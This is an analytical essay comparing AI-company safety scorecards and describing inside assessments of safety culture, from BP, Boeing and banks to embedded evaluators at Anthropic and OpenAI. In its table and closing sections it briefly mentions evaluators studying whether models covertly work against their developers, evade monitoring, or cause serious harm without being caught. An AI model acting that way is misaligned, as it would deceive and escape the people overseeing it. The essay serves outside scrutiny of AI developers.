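The institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The indicator closest to culture, one of four in the governance domain, covers whether staff feel able to report concerns and what has happened to those who did. For this indicator, the reviewers could sometimes compare a company's policy with its conduct. For example, they found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

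The reviewers had almost no information about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some saw little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies, an absence as ambiguous as a low count of internal reports.

The index's finding that safety rhetoric outpaces behaviour comes from a similar comparison. Reviewers contrasted the public messages of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with Google's political conduct, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They also criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53 and for backtracking on Illinois legislation within a month. These observations are useful, but they also cast doubt on much of the index's other evidence, because the institute cannot verify most of what companies report about themselves and has to assume that it is true. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each do best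 in the information sharing domain.

The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, but that indicator alone is too small to explain the result. More probably, the answers gave reviewers evidence they would otherwise have lacked, or the companies willing to answer were also more careful. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the index's first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Its failure to answer was not the only reason, because it also failed on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

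### Marking the documents

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates only the companies' safety frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth 25% of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. A bare mention of a practice usually earns 10% on a criterion, and a detailed commitment earns 75% or more. Words like "may" lower the score.

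Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median of the 12 companies was 18%. SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores and the passages it relied on, so readers can check them, which they cannot do with the index's confidential grades.

Culture makes up 10% of SaferAI's governance score, or 2.5% of the total. SaferAI divides it into tone from the top, risk culture and speak-up culture. A company that raised its risk culture score from 0 to 100% would therefore gain less than one percentage point overall.

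xAI came second of the 12 on culture, with 58% to Anthropic's 63%. Its score for risk culture was 50%, and SaferAI's explanation was that xAI's framework "uniquely includes mentions of surveys of employees". But the passage it quotes proposes asking staff for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as capability gains and benchmark results. Employees could forecast next year's benchmark results perfectly at a company where nobody dares to delay a launch. Another passage in the framework is more relevant. It says that a review after a dangerous event might consider whether a change in safety culture could have prevented it. SaferAI quotes this one under incident procedures.

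The 50% contributes only about 0.4 points to xAI's total of 16%, so it barely affects the overall ranking. But anyone who looks up the culture scores separately would conclude that xAI has one of the best safety cultures in the industry. The index's reviewers, by contrast, gave xAI an F for governance. Even a perfect reading of the framework would show only what xAI had written about culture, and SaferAI warns that its method can overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through.

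Companies that disclose a lot score better on both scorecards. Careful drafting also helps on SaferAI's, and willingness to answer questions helps on the index. A company with an excellent safety culture that wrote little down would do badly on both. A company with a poor safety culture could still score well, since a good legal team could write a detailed framework that engineers never read.

### Whether the rankings agree

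A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), was largely the work of Zach Stein-Perlman. It scored seven companies in seven categories, with weights from 27% for risk assessment down to 6% for planning. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers", but considered them much better than nothing. A reader asked what a score of 100% or 50% would mean. The order of the companies is easier to interpret than the percentages, though a commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* objected that the site rated companies' activities and left out their incentives. Stein-Perlman stopped updating the site in September 2025.

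The table ranks the five companies that all three scorecards cover.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.66) | 1 (34%) | 1 (27%) |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.28) | 2 (33%) | 3 (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (2.01) | 4 (20%) | 2 (21%) |
| Meta | 4 (1.32) | 3 (21%) | 4 (5%) |
| xAI | 5 (0.65) | 5 (16%) | 5 (3%) |

The index's ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the other two, which have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. With only five companies, two random rankings would reach 0.9 about 4% of the time. The agreement also depends on which edition of the index is used. The December 2025 edition placed xAI above Meta, and its correlation with SaferAI's ranking would have been 0.7 instead of 0.9.

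Some agreement is inevitable because the scorecards share sources. For its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, though the institute's own reviewers do the scoring. For existential safety, it uses AI Lab Watch's record of published research. The overlap was especially clear in the institute's earlier evidence sheet, *Risk Governance* (2025), which has the same culture criteria as SaferAI's paper and the same 50% for xAI's risk culture. A reader who saw that figure in both places might have thought two organisations had confirmed it separately.

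Suppose that a scorecard gives a favourable verdict to 80% of safety-first companies and 20% of others, a likelihood ratio of 4. One favourable verdict raises the probability that a company is safety-first from 50% to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94% (odds of 16 to 1). But if the second scorecard only repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%.

The table assumes that the second scorecard's verdict is either a copy of the first or an independent judgment with the same accuracy. Most real cases fall between these two.

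| How often the second copies the first | Both favourable | First favourable, second unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 50% |
| Half the time | 86% | 50% |
| Always | 80% | Cannot happen |

Copying makes agreement between scorecards less informative, but disagreement is as informative as ever, because compilers who depart from an earlier scorecard must have judged for themselves. In the most interesting disagreement, AI Lab Watch ranked Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta, while SaferAI put Meta ahead by one point. SaferAI explains that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch also counted safety research, where Google DeepMind scored 56% and Meta 28%. The two scorecards don't settle which company puts safety first, but they show that Google DeepMind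 does better on research than on written commitments.

### When companies work towards the grade

Goodhart's law applies to scorecards as well as to staff surveys. The index's web page lists ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some, such as restoring Anthropic's promise to pause, would require real sacrifices, while others, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, mainly require producing a document.

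SaferAI calculates that a company could score 54%, three times the median, just by rewriting its framework to include the best provision that any competitor has written for each criterion. G42's third place also shows how much drafting can matter. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. G42 scored 90% for having a management committee on risk, though the score cannot show whether the committee works well. No other company scored above 25% on that criterion.

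The index's history fits the same pattern. *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, from Tom's Guide, reports the grades from the first edition in 2024. Anthropic's overall score rose from 2.13 in that edition to 2.66 in summer 2026.

| Domain | Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic, 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | D+ | B- | D- | C |
| Transparency, later information sharing | D+ | B+ | D | B- |
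| Governance | C+ | B | D+ | C- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | D |

Both companies improved most in the areas where published documents count most, and hardly at all on harms or on plans for superhuman AI. The comparison is rough, because the institute reduced its indicators from 42 to 37 and changed some reviewers. New transparency laws, rather than the index, could also have caused the improvement. Either way, a company's higher overall score is weak evidence that its priorities have changed.

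Defenders of scorecards can make a strong case that better disclosure is itself a gain. Because both versions of xAI's framework were public, SaferAI could show that the company weakened it in August 2025. In the earlier version, xAI promised to notify law enforcement of an imminent threat "immediately", while in the later one it says that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind likewise replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Outsiders would not have noticed either change if the companies had not published their frameworks.

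Disclosure that helps hold companies to account can stop being useful for comparing them. By June 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies. If the other seven followed because the index rewards it, their staff might be better protected, but having a policy would no longer distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Replacing indicators regularly would make them harder to target but would also make trends harder to follow. The institute has mostly chosen stability. It kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on military use and on safety incidents, where a company cannot improve its record just by rewriting a policy.

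Scorecards can also reveal gaps that show up however the criteria are weighted. In SaferAI's ratings, all 12 companies scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A company could raise that score with a one-sentence commitment, but evaluators could then quote it if the company tried to suppress a report.

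## Assessors with access inside the company

People who compile scorecards can read a company's safety framework but can't see whether its engineers follow it. An assessor inside the company can question the engineers, read their test records and sit in on the meetings where managers decide whether a model is ready. Assessors have studied safety culture this way at refineries, an aircraft maker, a railway and dozens of banks. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators some of this access.

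### How an inside assessment works

Assessors usually start with a staff survey, which helps them decide where to look. For example, a team deserves more of their time if its manager rates it far higher than its members do. Assessors then interview people at every rank, speaking to junior staff without their managers present. An interviewer can ask for an example, notice that it contradicts an earlier answer, and ask about the contradiction.

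People misremember events or describe them too favorably, so assessors also read what staff wrote at the time, such as minutes, test logs and incident reports. They watch some meetings to see who objects and how the person in charge responds.

Tracing past conflicts between safety and schedule is probably the most informative step. If testers once asked for three more weeks before a launch, an assessor can find their first written warning, follow it up the hierarchy, interview both sides and check when the company launched. The assessor then compares these findings with the survey. Suppose 90% of staff agree that the company delays a launch when a safety test conflicts with the date, but it did so in only two of the eight conflicts traced. Staff may not know what happened, or they may have given the answer that sounds right, and the assessor can go back and ask them.

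Who chooses the conflicts matters a great deal. Suppose a company had 40 conflicts in the past year and decided 10 of them against safety. If managers choose eight for the assessors, they can easily find eight that were decided in favor of safety. If the assessors draw eight at random, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one that was decided against it. But they need a complete list to draw from, and even that will leave out conflicts that nobody dared to raise, which assessors can hear about only in interviews.

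Staff may not want to be interviewed. *Can a company really measure its own Safety Culture?* (Perry, Hannevik and Grøndahl, 2016) describes how DNV GL, a certification and advisory company with about 15,000 staff, assessed itself. An outside firm ran the survey, and 72% of staff replied. DNV GL's own people did the interviews, and only 54 of the 269 randomly chosen employees took part. Many of the others were away or uncomfortable speaking English, but Perry and colleagues suspect that some did not want to discuss safety frankly with a colleague. The interviewers thought that their being insiders might have made some people more open and others less so.

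### The Baker Panel and Texas City

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. On the recommendation of the Chemical Safety Board, the federal body investigating the accident, BP set up and paid for an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries. About 7,500 people answered its questionnaire, and the panel interviewed more than 700, from hourly workers to senior executives.

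The panel concluded in its 2007 report that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. The panel found an open and trusting atmosphere at the Cherry Point refinery and a generally good one at Carson, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting.

Nobody appears to have tested whether these verdicts predicted the five refineries' later safety records. Some later events fit them. In 2009, regulators fined BP $87 million over hazards it had failed to correct at Texas City, and in 2022 a fire at Toledo killed two workers. But regulators were watching Texas City unusually closely, and a fire 15 years later is weak evidence that a 2007 assessment was accurate.

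An assessment made before the explosion came closer to predicting it. In late 2004, BP hired a consultancy, Telos, to study the culture at Texas City. Telos collected more than 1,000 questionnaires and interviewed more than 100 people. In January 2005, two months before the explosion, it reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". This was a much better warning than the flattering surveys taken before the Norwegian gas blowout and the Dutch helicopter accident, but like them, it is known mainly because an accident followed.

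### Boeing's managers and staff

The 2020 law that followed the two 737 MAX crashes required the FAA to convene an expert panel to assess Boeing's safety culture. The panel's 24 members reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, visited six sites and took part in more than 250 interviews.

In February 2024, the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Boeing had written policies and launched programmes, but many employees did not know what these were for. Interviewees in various jobs doubted that the company's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation. An assessor who had spoken only to executives would have heard about the programmes but little about employees' doubts.

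A panel covering a door opening had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight a month earlier. The experts gathered much of their evidence before that accident but published their conclusions after it, so those conclusions cannot count as a successful prediction. As with BP, no published study appears to have tested the assessment against Boeing's later conduct.

### When interviews contradict questionnaires

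*Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) provides the clearest comparison of the two methods. It reports two assessments of Norway's national rail administration by the consultancy DNV. The questionnaire response rate was 74% in 2010 and almost 80% in 2011. Over the two years, the consultants also held more than 200 interviews of about 70 minutes each.

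On the questionnaire, employees gave the organisation high marks for reporting problems. In interviews, the consultants learned that staff reported technical faults, such as broken signals, but not mistakes or rule violations by themselves or their colleagues. Staff thought reporting a colleague was disloyal, and they feared punishment. The high score was therefore accurate only for technical faults.

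DNV also found that managers gave much higher ratings on questions containing the word "safety". When the consultants asked why, one manager said the word set off "organisational reflexes", while other questions made people think. This is unusually direct evidence of staff giving the answer that sounds right, and questionnaire designers can respond by leaving the word out.

As the consultants were finishing their first interviews, runaway freight wagons killed three people in Oslo. The consultants had already noticed that staff took safety for granted, but had not yet published anything that could count as a forecast. In the 2011 assessment, they concluded that the administration's attempts to improve had the same organisational weaknesses those attempts were meant to fix.

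Rolfsen concludes that nobody should assess safety culture with questionnaires alone. DNV has an interest in that conclusion because it sells assessments that include interviews. Also, nobody independently counted the unreported mistakes. But the interviewees were admitting something unflattering, which makes their account more believable than the high scores.

### Supervising culture in banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank began to supervise behaviour and culture in the institutions it regulates, using organisational psychologists as well as financial experts. Its book *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015) describes the method, which the bank had by then used in about 50 assessments. Supervisors read board minutes, survey and interview directors and staff, and attend board meetings. They might look at whether a dominant chief executive discourages objections,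 or whether directors approve risky proposals without discussion.

Unlike a consultant, the central bank can require changes, which makes its assessments harder to validate. If supervisors warn that a bank's board ignores bad news and the board reforms, the bank may stay out of trouble because the board heeded a correct warning. The warning would then look like a false alarm in a simple comparison of warnings with later failures. Researchers could get around this by having supervisors score some banks privately and delay any intervention, but few regulators would agree to leave a problem alone for the sake of research. No published study appears to show that the Dutch assessments predict later misconduct or losses.

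### METR at Anthropic

Outside evaluators of AI used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Since norms are part of culture, this is also a reason to study culture.

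In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded assessors ongoing access similar to an employee's. The company began in October with six people from the non-profit METR. They have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

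METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Its funding comes from other sources, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. By contrast, Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consultancy that will also embed evaluators at the company, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

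On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing.

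A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the redacted material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused, saying the material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

The assessment still produced one finding relevant to culture, because METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was not false,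 and its researchers thought their estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public version sounded more certain than the private one, and an outsider could not have noticed the difference.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of those two pilots. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for the others.

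| Assessor | Subject | Team or duration | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | Two planned assessments | The first phase covers a single training run |
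| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Embedded interpretability researchers | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. If OpenAI refuses a request for access, Transluce will say so in its report and explain how the refusal affected its conclusions. It will also give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its six weeks on site begin in early December, so it cannot finish before 2027. Apollo Research's pilot runs until about March.

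Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contact Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

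A company-approved list of interviewees can hide a problem even if everyone on it is honest. Suppose 20 of 100 staff have seen a safety test cut short. An assessor who interviews ten staff at random has a 90% chance of reaching at least one of those 20. If the assessor must choose the ten from an approved list of 30 that includes only two of the 20, the chance drops to 56%.

The rule on publishing what staff say would also seriously hinder a study of culture. An assessor can check a claim about a model against test records, but there may be no record to support an engineer's remark that colleagues have stopped asking for more time. The rule does allow Apollo Research to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Readers would learn from repeated refusals that staff had said things the company did not want to vouch for.

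### Whether anyone is assessing culture

None of these assessors has announced an assessment of safety culture. METR lists alignment, control (whether AI agents could do serious harm without being caught) and the acceleration of research as its subjects. OpenAI's four agreements cover models, tests and monitoring.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) comes closest to describing a safety culture assessment from inside a company. It says that embedded evaluators can follow the decisions behind a model, speak directly to employees, "assess how a company operates" and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. Evaluators could use this access to assess safety culture, but the work the document lists for Accenture consists of testing models and their safeguards.

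Technical assessors can still come across evidence about culture. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic report which argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report supported it. Among other criticisms, it faulted a staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. One miscounted response is a minor error, but if assessors found many such errors, all favouring the company, they would learn something about how it treats inconvenient evidence.

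Assessors may not need many people to cover culture as well. If METR's six staff each held two interviews a week, they would match the Boeing panel's 250 interviews in about five months. But interviewing people about fear and deadlines takes different skills from testing models, and the Dutch central bank hired psychologists to do it.

### How independent an embedded assessor can be

People behave better when they know that someone is watching. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used electronic sensors in a Canadian hospital and found that staff cleaned their hands about three times as often when they could see an auditor. A manager at an AI company may likewise invite objections only when METR is in the room. Assessors can limit the effect by staying for months, until people tire of being polite, and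 by relying on messages written before they arrived. They can also compare what they observe with earlier records. If testers win every argument in the meetings that assessors attend but lost most of those in the previous year's minutes, the minutes are probably more representative.

Staff may also be careful about what they tell an assessor, particularly at OpenAI after the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact there.

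Assessors who take no money from a company still depend on it for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies affected its process, including how it handled disputes over redactions and some unflattering claims. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

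METR's critical review in May partly answers this concern, since an assessor afraid of losing access would have been tempted to leave out the miscounted survey response. But the review agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion. A harder test will come when an assessor believes a profitable model is unsafe and the company disagrees. Publishing the terms of access helps in the meantime, because outsiders would notice if a company cut an assessor's access after an unfavourable report.

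Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, government supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison suggests that a company can keep operating while outsiders read its files. It is weaker on independence, because banks cannot choose or remove their examiners, and the agencies that employ the examiners can order changes. Even so, examiners can become too deferential. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described excessive deference to the banks and staff who were afraid to speak up. If this can happen to examiners backed by legal powers, there is more reason to worry about assessors who have none. Rotating assessors regularly would help, as would barring them from moving straight to a job at the company they assessed.

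Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could verify. The objection is especially strong for culture, since an auditor cannot confirm a claim like "we put safety first". Before examining a company's records, an assessor could ask it to commit to claims that can be checked, such as "no launch in the past year went ahead with unfinished safety tests".

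### Audits required by law

Illinois will be the first American state to require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A legal requirement prevents a company from cancelling an audit after an unwelcome finding, which it can do under current arrangements.

Access inside a company does not make auditors independent if the company chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution.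 The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate their effects, but it is good evidence that the terms of an auditor's appointment affect what the auditor reports.

Pollution is easier to recheck than culture because a second auditor can put another probe in the same chimney. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be to give two teams of auditors the same random sample of past conflicts between safety and schedule, and see whether they agree on which took priority in each case and why.
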